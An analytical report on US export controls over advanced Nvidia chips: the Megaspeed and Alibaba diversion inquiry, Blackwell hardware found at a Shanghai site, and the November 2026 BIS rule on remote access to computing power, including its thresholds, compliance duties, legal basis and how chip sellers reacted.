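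The deposit per system almost equals the order price, so Apex may have been advancing the full cost of the hardware. Datasection, by comparison, expected its customer to pay no more than 29 per cent in advance. A supplier who knew of such terms would have found it hard to argue that the chips were not "for" Alibaba under the broad reading of the 2023 rule, though under the narrow reading they were for Megaspeed.

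Megaspeed says it is a cloud business that complies with American export controls, and Nvidia called it "a small commercial cloud" of a kind the rules allowed. Alibaba denies diverting chips, but neither its denial nor Megaspeed's covers renting computing power.

The available documents do not show which chips Alibaba used. Reuters found nothing in the internal records that identified the end users or established that Chinese companies had logged in. It is also unclear whether Alibaba used more than half of any data centre's computing power, the point at which BIS now says some older sales needed a licence.

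### Whether chips went to China

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. This worried American officials because smugglers sometimes display equipment for an inspection and then ship it elsewhere. The equipment may also have been waiting for installation, since Megaspeed had bought about a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia technology that summer. Three people familiar with the inspection described it to The New York Times, which reported that officials suspected diversion but had no conclusive evidence.

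In December 2025 Bloomberg reported a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the data centres it appeared to use. 136,000 chips, about half of them Blackwells, would draw roughly 200 megawatts with their servers, before cooling. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from the data-centre company DayOne. That is enough for about 10,000 Blackwells.

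Megaspeed had other sites, including space at Bridge Data Centres' Malaysian hub. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge later gave that space to another cloud provider. An investigator with all of Megaspeed's leases and electricity bills could estimate fairly well how many chips it was running at any time. An outside reporter may miss a building, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove that chips left the country.

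Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. It says BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it and found no violations, according to Mint. The claim about BIS is hard to reconcile with the report that the agency's 2024 visit increased officials' concerns, and with the criminal investigation that followed. Nvidia said it had visited several times and that all the chips were accounted for. An outsider would need the serial numbers from the shipments and the inspections to check this, and neither company has published them.

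C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that moved through Malaysia, India and Vietnam to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS does not attribute these shipments to Megaspeed, which it discusses separately as a case of opaque ownership.

### The Blackwells in Shanghai

In late November 2026, Bloomberg found records of Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre that has several connections to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The report, republished by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, relies on documents from borrowers who had pledged equipment as security for loans.

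Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14.4 million, and offered a rack of 72 GB300-generation chips as collateral. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the rack's serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker that would not identify the original buyer. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s. A third, Shanghai Longjie, pledged servers with Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

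The connections vary in strength:

- Megaspeed used an artist's image of the site, called the Yangtze River Delta Project, when describing its largest data centre to investors in 2024.
- Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".
- 7Road owns 16.7 per cent of Kezhan. The rest belongs ultimately to NeXPower Japan, which the Chinese business magazine Caixin says Alice Huang controls.

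Kezhan also received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document described the contents as storage chassis, but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost about $264,000, which is far too much for a storage chassis but normal for an eight-chip Hopper server. At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 servers. Bloomberg did not identify the sender.

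The loan documents are good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, because a lender has reason to check that its collateral exists. They are much weaker evidence of Megaspeed's involvement, and Bloomberg found nothing to show that the company had sent the hardware there. The GB300 rack in particular may have come from somewhere else, because such racks began reaching customers around mid-2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The GB200 and H200 servers are old enough to have come through Megaspeed, but many other buyers had the same models.

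Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang* calls the discovery the first documented evidence of advanced Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre despite the restrictions. Bloomberg claims only that these are the first Blackwells found at a Chinese site linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The scale is also unclear, because local media describe a site designed for up to 800,000 servers, but the two Blackwell entries and Kezhan's H200s total only a few hundred chips.

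### Two years from investigation to blacklist

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments gave these dates in a joint statement in mid-November 2026, which The Korea Times reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

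In October 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. It gave no reason for the lack of orders, although by then it had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months. A company may stop selling as a precaution without believing its customer broke the law, but investors and legislators would have read Nvidia's statement differently had they known about the refusal.

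After reading the October reports, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary to request an investigation (Cotton, 2025), although The New York Times, which he cited, had reported that one was already under way. He treated Megaspeed as "yet another case of diversion", which went further than the evidence.

Singapore and Malaysia are investigating the movement of hardware, not its rental. Singapore's government says it has looked into potential false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on elsewhere. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company would not in itself break Singapore's law. Malaysia is checking whether anyone re-exported chips in breach of its own law. In late November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, confirmed that the Singapore investigation was continuing,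 according to Mint's *US blacklists Alibaba-linked Apex Enterprise, Megaspeed, 5 others*.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, a week after issuing its rule on remote access. It also listed Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Megaspeed (Thailand), PT Megaspeed International and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies any item covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* notes a 30-day grace period for goods already in transit.

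BIS listed the seven companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the listing does not establish that any of them diverted chips. BIS has not said what it found about Apex in particular. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to use all legal means to defend itself.

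BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry said the firm was not a Malaysian company, data-centre operator or tenant, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026). "PT" usually marks an Indonesian limited company, so it is probably Megaspeed's Indonesian business. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the ministry nonetheless planned to tell Malaysian data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

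Critics asked why the listing had taken so long. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly blamed the Commerce Department. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS had added no company to the list since October 2025, so the delay was not unique to Megaspeed. It also mattered less because Nvidia had stopped supplying the company 17 months earlier.

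Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing had a loophole. BIS had omitted a footnote that extends the restriction to many foreign-made goods, and factories in Taiwan make most Nvidia chips. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed advanced AI chips was now unlawful wherever they were made. BIS has the better argument for those chips because a separate provision already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out. McGuire's criticism still holds for some less powerful foreign-made chips.

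The listing quickly affected Megaspeed's access to data centres as well as to chips. DayOne began contacting its lenders the next day and told them it was ending Speedmatrix's lease. Ending the lease could make the chips harder to trace, because whatever Speedmatrix kept in the 18-megawatt space has to move to another building or pass to another owner.

### What Nvidia's approval covered

Megaspeed's status as an Nvidia partner helped make it look like a safe customer, though it was not an export licence. Nvidia established that Megaspeed had a parent company outside China and no Chinese shareholders. Both findings match the filings. Nvidia also visited the data centres and looked for its chips.

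Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, said that Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies should have made Nvidia question the sales. Four days is very little time to investigate a new owner, unless Nvidia had begun before Megaspeed was sold. The share register did not show how a company with $5.7 million in cash would pay for its orders, or why most of its directors lived in China.

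Nvidia may have known that Alibaba was likely to be Megaspeed's main user. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, in Hindustan Times, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, before the chip controls, with the idea that Alibaba would rent Nvidia hardware owned by the company that became Megaspeed. The *Financial Times* reported that Megaspeed later used its relationship with Alibaba to win partner status. If both reports are right, Nvidia knew about the likely arrangement and counted it in Megaspeed's favour. Under the rules as most companies then read them, Nvidia had no duty to treat it as a problem.

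Nvidia approved Megaspeed in November 2023, months before the large shipments began, so the approval could not have shown whether chips would be diverted. The later visits were the only real check on where the chips went, and their value depends on how many of the 136,000 chips Nvidia matched to a serial number.

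## The November 2026 rule on remote access: what it requires and how it is calculated

Nvidia checked Megaspeed's owners and looked for its chips, but most companies understood the export rules to mean that it did not have to find out who was renting the chips. BIS changed this with an interim final rule, which it announced on 15 November 2026, filed for public inspection the next day and published on 19 November. Such a rule binds companies as soon as the agency publishes it, and the agency collects comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

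The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to announce that others wrote its rule, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

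The rule's full text is in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Because of a presidential order, BIS uses "super intelligence", or SI, where its older rules used "artificial intelligence". BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the existing ban on supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence. The main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR, which covers data centres that rent computing power to restricted companies. BIS also added a licence requirement for five countries and explained in the preamble how it interprets the 2023 rule.

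### What section 744.24 covers

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A supplier to Norway therefore has the same duty as a supplier to Malaysia.

The rule covers the chips BIS already controlled under code 3A090 of its control list and the computers containing them under 4A090, along with related entries, software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own entry under 3A090. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the technical limits for these codes have not changed. A chip just under the limits, such as the graphics cards that Chinese companies bought in large numbers in 2026, therefore adds nothing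 to the total.

A foreign-made product can normally fall outside the EAR if American parts make up a small enough share of it. BIS withdrew that allowance for anyone who knows the product is going to a prohibited use, so putting Nvidia chips into a Taiwanese server doesn't exempt the server from the rule. A supplier also can't rely on a licence exception unless BIS creates one.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Katten lists 24 countries in the group, though nearly all the known rentals involve China. Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, is restricted because of its parent.

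### Counting to 12 million

An operator calculates the aggregate TPP by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that chip's TPP and adding the results. BIS did not give a hardware equivalent for the threshold, but National Law Review did.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
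| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A total of 758 H100s would barely pass the limit, at 12,000,656 (758 × 15,832). In practice, an operator would reach it with its ninety-fifth eight-chip server. Three GB300 racks total about 11.7 million, and a fourth raises that to 15.6 million.

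All the large clusters in the earlier cases are well above the threshold.

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented chain | 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | 1.3 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,300, if B200-class | 82.8 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent's reported deals, as Tan counts them | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| The same deals after the change to B300s in Sydney | 5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s | 720 million | 60 |
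| Aolani's plan for ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have treated annual purchases of more than twice that amount as a small order, although it counted what a customer bought, while the new rule counts the capacity that restricted companies can use. Still, 758 H100s are a small cluster. They draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to take a closer look, and would need more than a year to finish the illustrative training run of 10^25 operations.

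Tan had proposed that BIS examine only clusters large enough to train a frontier model. BIS set a much lower threshold, partly because it says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes fewer chips. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a big cluster from small contracts. But the BIS staff who review large rentals will also have to judge many ordinary ones that pose little risk.

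Because TPP measures the rate of computing rather than the total amount, a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for five years is under the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a weekend is over it. The first company gets more than 600 times as much computing done. The threshold is also a fixed number, so it takes fewer chips to reach it with each new generation.

### Several sites and several tenants

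An operator can't stay below 12 million TPP by dividing one tenant's chips between connected buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. If a tenant rents 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm from the same neocloud, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the neocloud runs both sites as one pool, the total is 12.7 million and the rental needs a licence. It apparently doesn't need one if the sites operate independently. Many real networks fall between these cases, for example by sharing storage but scheduling jobs separately.

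The rule is even less clear about how to count several tenants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that it does not clearly settle whether an operator must combine the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. If ten unrelated Shanghai start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but their combined total is 15.8 million.

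BIS's introduction supports both answers, since it refers to computing power for both "companies" and "an entity". Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which suggests that the ten start-ups would not need a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to measure their whole customer base. Counting each group separately better fits BIS's concern with large training runs. Counting all groups together would stop one developer from avoiding the rule by using ten shell companies, but the operator of a big cloud region with a few hundred small Chinese customers would then need a licence to serve any of them.

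### Access through someone else

The licence requirement covers both direct and indirect access. Datasection's contract for Sydney is with NowNaw, a Tokyo company, but a supplier that knows NowNaw will pass the capacity to Tencent must treat Tencent as the user. The new rule is much clearer on this point than the 2023 rule.

BIS went further in the preamble. According to Holland & Knight, a supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that the data centre serves a customer that is outside the restricted group but trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. A contractor in Seoul that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for Alibaba is an obvious substitute for Alibaba renting the chips itself. But the wording about providing models is so broad that, read literally, it could also apply to a European developer that trains a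 model on the same number of rented chips and sells a Shanghai bank access to it. The bank would have no access to the chips, and selling it the model may be lawful.

Operators can learn about such arrangements only from their customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite their contracts, and their customers to rewrite theirs, so that each company can find out who ultimately benefits from the computing.

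### What a seller has to find out

As elsewhere in the EAR, a supplier's awareness of a high probability that something is true counts as "knowledge". A new note to section 744.24 sets out how a supplier can show it lacked knowledge. To do this, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own "know your customer" checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

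If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can still proceed if it resolves the doubt first. Before November, a supplier that never heard about a tenant was generally not liable. The rule also weakens confidentiality clauses. Datasection refused to tell reporters who its main customer was, as it was entitled to do, but a server maker that gets the same reply must now stop the sale or identify the customer another way.

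The ownership check is wider than the licence requirement. Suppose a Singapore start-up that is 40 per cent owned by a Shanghai investment fund wants to rent 1,000 H100s. Its headquarters are in Singapore and it may have no ultimate parent, so on the plain wording the rental needs no licence, but the check would still turn up the fund. Holland & Knight think the note uses "ultimate parent" broadly, to cover control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes companies owned or controlled from China as restricted users in their own right. A cautious supplier would probably ask BIS before shipping to a data centre with such a tenant.

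The note requires information about the data centre's checks rather than a list of its customers. A supplier might receive a well-written screening policy and still not know whether the operator follows it.

When suppliers ship controlled chips without a licence, they must also tell the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later uses the chips for restricted tenants. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), they must direct the recipient to BIS's guidance on customer checks as well. A data centre that has received such a notice will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

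### When the tenant arrives after the chips

In the hypothetical chain, the Shanghai developer's subsidiary signed up five months after the 1,000 H100s had shipped, and nobody needed a licence under the 2023 rule as companies understood it. Suppose the same thing happens in 2027, with the data centre in Norway.

In April the seller must obtain the data centre's customer checks. If they are adequate and no restricted tenant is expected, it can ship without a licence, as long as it sends the notice. The owner has the same duties when it leases the servers in July. But the September rental would give a restricted company access to 15.8 million TPP. BIS treats this change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even though the servers stay in the same racks, so someone must get a licence before the tenant logs in.

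BIS places this duty on the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer. According to WilmerHale, it covers anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. But if the reseller in Japan does not disclose the tenant's name, the neocloud could breach the rule without realising it, although whether the neocloud had "knowledge" would depend on what it had asked.

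BIS set a 90-day deadline for services that were already running on 19 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that it falls on 17 February 2027 and says operators need a licence by then, not just an application. Comments on the rule close 29 days before the deadline, so operators cannot realistically wait to see whether BIS amends it. The deadline would apply to Nscale if it is still renting 2,304 B200s to Spring in Norway. An operator whose Chinese tenant had not started by 19 November does not get the 90 days and needs a licence before the tenant starts.

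The deadline applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS did not define. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP is significant. BIS was also vague about the consequences of missing the deadline. An operator that does so may "face future export restrictions", which could mean a refusal of new chips or a place on the Entity List. It is not clear that continuing the service is itself a violation, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

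BIS will consider applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on direct sales to Chinese companies, where it presumes denial for all but some weaker chips. Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore still have a better chance of renting Blackwells than of buying them, but it would now need BIS's approval to rent them.

### The more-than-half reading of the 2023 rule

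Section 744.24 applies from November 2026. In the rule's preamble, BIS also interprets section 744.23, the older licence requirement for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and applies that interpretation back to 2023. Holland & Knight quote BIS as writing that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS reads "for" as including "on behalf of". Under that reading, a supplier needed a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre. BIS defines "primary" as more than half of the total computing power.

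Unlike the 12-million threshold, which depends on the size of the cluster, this test depends on the tenant's share of the data centre. Suppose a small operator has 100 H100s and rents 60 of them to a Shanghai start-up. Because the start-up uses 60 per cent of the data centre, the sale would need a licence under BIS's reading of the old rule if the supplier knew of the plan, even though the 60 chips have less than a tenth of the computing power that section 744.24 requires. Now suppose ByteDance rents 40,000 of the 100,000 B200s at a large campus. BIS's reading of the old rule would not cover this, because ByteDance's share is below half, even though the aggregate TPP is 120 times the new threshold.

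The result also depends on what counts as the data centre. Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian building that holds 7,000 others. A Chinese company that rents all 1,000 uses 100 per cent of the neocloud's chips but 12.5 per cent of the building's. BIS refers to "the data center computing capacity", which suggests it means the whole building. A supplier in 2024 may not have known what else was in the building.

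The Datasection contracts look most exposed under this reading, because a single customer reserved each cluster exclusively and agreed to do so before the servers arrived. INF Tech's position is harder to judge without knowing what else Indosat ran at its Jakarta site. For the rule to apply in each case, the supplier must also have known of the plan when it shipped the chips, as Aivres reportedly did in Jakarta.

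The ordinary meaning of "for" supports BIS's reading. No definition in the 2023 rule ruled it out, and companies that wanted certainty could have asked BIS for an opinion.

Lawyers nevertheless have good reasons to object. National Law Review complains that BIS has made the restriction on renting retroactive, although the 2023 provision did not expressly mention delivering computing power as a service. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, relies on the 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, to conclude that data centres were free to provide remote access until the new rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

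BIS's own conduct also counts against its reading. Its May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies covered only weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. If a Chinese company's use of more than half a data centre had been enough since 2023, BIS would naturally have issued a much wider warning. Nobody could have worked out a 50 per cent limit from the words "for an entity", which equally support a limit of 25 per cent or exclusive use.

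BIS also wrote that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", but a supplier that does so largely concedes BIS's interpretation. If it stays silent and BIS turns out to be right, it risks a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale, or up to $200 million for a sale the size of the Jakarta deal. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything. The 2023 reading may give prosecutors another argument against deliberate evaders, but a penalty would be hard to justify for a supplier that relied in good faith on fifteen-year-old official advice.

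### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

Since 19 November 2026, section 742.6 of the EAR has also required suppliers to get a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips. For example, a supplier needs a licence to provide a Malaysian hospital with eight H100s for medical imaging, even if no foreigner will log in. BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted from there. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

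BIS will review these applications case by case and consider how well the country enforces export controls and works with American officials. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's permit requirement for AI chip exports could therefore help its data centres obtain licences.

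No licence is needed under this requirement if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the supplier reports to BIS each month on the companies involved, their ultimate parents, and the model, TPP and quantity of the chips. Microsoft could therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centres without waiting for approval, while Datasection, a Japanese company, would need a licence for new chips in Bangkok.

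WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres run by companies with American headquarters, so Microsoft would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance. BIS may not learn of such a tenant from the monthly reports. Suppliers have to name any end users other than the main recipient, but in ordinary export practice an end user is a company that receives the hardware. However, BIS also uses the phrase "remote end user", so a large tenant arguably belongs in the reports too.

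Advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates have generally needed a licence since 2023, but in July 2026 BIS issued a rule giving the country more favourable treatment. The November rule keeps those terms. Holland & Knight describe an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS applies a presumption of approval to other transactions, according to A&O Shearman, while suppliers to Singapore now face a stricter case-by-case review. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is still subject to section 744.24 if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

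The following table applies the rule to the 1,000 H100s in each of several locations. In each case the operator is not American, no preapproved entity is involved, and the supplier knows who the tenant will be.

| Location of the data centre | Ordinary local tenant | Tenant with a Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
| Norway or Japan | No licence | Licence under section 744.24 |
| Malaysia or Singapore | Licence for the destination | Licences on both grounds |
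| United Arab Emirates | Licence, with a presumption of approval | Licences on both grounds |
| United States | No export licence | No export licence |

Shipments already on their way when the rule came out can still arrive under the old terms if the supplier completes them within 30 days, by 19 December.

### Recommender systems and American data centres

BIS exempted data centres from section 744.24 where restricted companies use the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. BIS does not consider such systems a comparable security threat. A system qualifies only if its developers designed it exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, and the tenant uses it for nothing else. Greenberg Traurig notes that a system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

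ByteDance is the obvious beneficiary, because TikTok depends on ranking videos. It could rent 10,000 B200s in Norway for that purpose without a licence, provided the supplier reported the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. If ByteDance used the same chips at night to train its chatbot Doubao, the exemption would no longer apply. An operator that doesn't monitor its tenants' work would struggle to distinguish the two uses.

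Katten has also found a contradiction in how BIS treats recommender systems. The body of the rule exempts them with no time limit, but under the preamble, operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, but Katten advises companies to confirm with BIS before relying on the exemption.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 controls exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and National Law Review notes that the EAR define a transfer as a change within a foreign country. Chips in Virginia have not left the United States, so renting them out needs no licence. Oracle could therefore keep renting American-based chips to ByteDance, as it reportedly did in 2024. BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act to restrict such rentals, and the Senate has not passed it.

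The gap gives Chinese developers a reason to move their work to American data centres. That shift led Tan to favour closing both routes at once. If the purpose is to keep Chinese companies from building advanced models on American chips, exempting chips in the United States makes little sense except as a consequence of BIS's limited powers.

### Whether BIS has the power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its powers mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), another BIS rule from the same month, summarises them. The Act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under American jurisdiction, list foreign users and end uses that threaten national security, and restrict supplies to them. BIS may also take other actions necessary to carry out the Act, unless a law forbids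 them.

On this view, BIS is still regulating goods. A data centre that serves restricted companies is an end use, and BIS has long required licences for chips going to particular end uses, such as supercomputers in China. A later change of tenant counts as a transfer because the EAR's definition of a transfer includes a change in end use.

WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports every part of the rule, given BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed a change in the law. Congress described that bill as expanding BIS's authority, but BIS then issued its rule without relying on the bill.

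The history of the bill is awkward for BIS, but it does not settle whether the agency already has the power to control data centres abroad. An agency can support a law that removes doubt about powers it already has. The House version would also cover users of chips inside the United States and many goods besides AI chips, so it would add a great deal even if BIS already had that power.

BIS's case is much stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. It is strongest where a supplier wants to ship new chips to a data centre with a known Chinese tenant, because BIS can refuse a physical export based on what will happen to the chips afterwards. Most of the large clusters still under construction fall into this category.

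It is less clear that a change of tenant counts as a change of use. If a neocloud in Norway stops renting 1,000 H100s to a local bank and rents them to a Shanghai developer instead, the hardware stays with the same operator in the same building, and both customers may be training language models. BIS has to argue that the customer's nationality changes the use of the chips, which is possible but stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the same problem with the example of a chip that never moves.

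The 90-day deadline for existing services has the weakest legal basis, because neither the chips nor the tenant changes. This may be why BIS chose the vague threat of "future export restrictions". It may lack the power to order a Norwegian company to stop serving a customer, but it can refuse to let that company have more American chips. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business would probably comply rather than challenge the deadline in court.

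A legal challenge would be difficult in any case. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control work from most of the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A judge may therefore first consider the question when a company contests a penalty. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, which would help the company. But a court might be reluctant to overrule the government on national security, and could avoid the larger question by deciding the case on what the supplier knew.

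## November and December 2026: how suppliers responded, and whether the real user can be verified

Within a week of the November rule taking effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips had set a stricter rule of their own, telling neoclouds that they would not supply chips if the neocloud rented any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays this from a CNBC report of 26 November that cited two unnamed people, so it is unclear how many sellers have done this.

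BIS requires a licence only when restricted companies get more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the computing power of about 330 B200s. These sellers would refuse to supply a neocloud in Frankfurt that rents one eight-chip server to the German branch of a Chinese carmaker, although eight chips are far below the threshold. Even Nvidia had previously objected only to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

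### Why sellers went further than the rule

A ban is much easier for a seller to apply than the threshold, because the seller only has to ask one question and keep the answer on file. To apply the threshold, the seller has to know where each tenant's parent is headquartered, how many chips each tenant uses and whether the operator's sites are linked. It also has to decide whether to add separate Chinese tenants together, which the rule doesn't settle.

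Suppliers also face a legal risk from the data centre's renters. Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* cites a warning from lawyers at Morrison Foerster that suppliers may have to assess renters they never deal with. If the data centre gives too little information about its customer checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

Refusing a sale costs little while chips are scarce. Suppose a seller would make $2 million on a $20 million order. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $40 million, so the seller should refuse if it thinks the chance of paying that penalty is above 5 per cent. If another buyer will take the same servers for 1 per cent less, refusing costs only $200,000, and a 0.5 per cent chance of the penalty is enough to justify refusing.

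Some sellers may also be worried about old deals because of how BIS now interprets the 2023 rule. The politics gave them another reason for caution. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy over Jensen Huang had driven the rule. Even if he is wrong, few sellers would have wanted to justify renting to a Chinese customer to BIS that month.

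The ban has a weakness, because a neocloud that rents its chips to a reseller in Tokyo can honestly promise that it has no Chinese customers even if the reseller has several.

### Nvidia's halt on server shipments

In the same week, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had stopped its manufacturing partners from shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The story, which CNA carried as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, relies on three unnamed people. They said partners such as Dell and Supermicro had told buyers about the halt, and that it might be temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

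Nvidia's halt may be less drastic than it sounds, because most new shipments to these countries already needed a licence under the November rule. The people quoted did not say whether Nvidia also stopped servers for American companies or servers already in transit, which would go beyond the rule.

An executive at a cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the licence as the 90-day deadline approached. The sums involved are large. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although that includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

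Aolani's plan to rent 36,000 B200s to ByteDance may fail. Some of the bankers who had agreed to finance it have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance might drop the deal.

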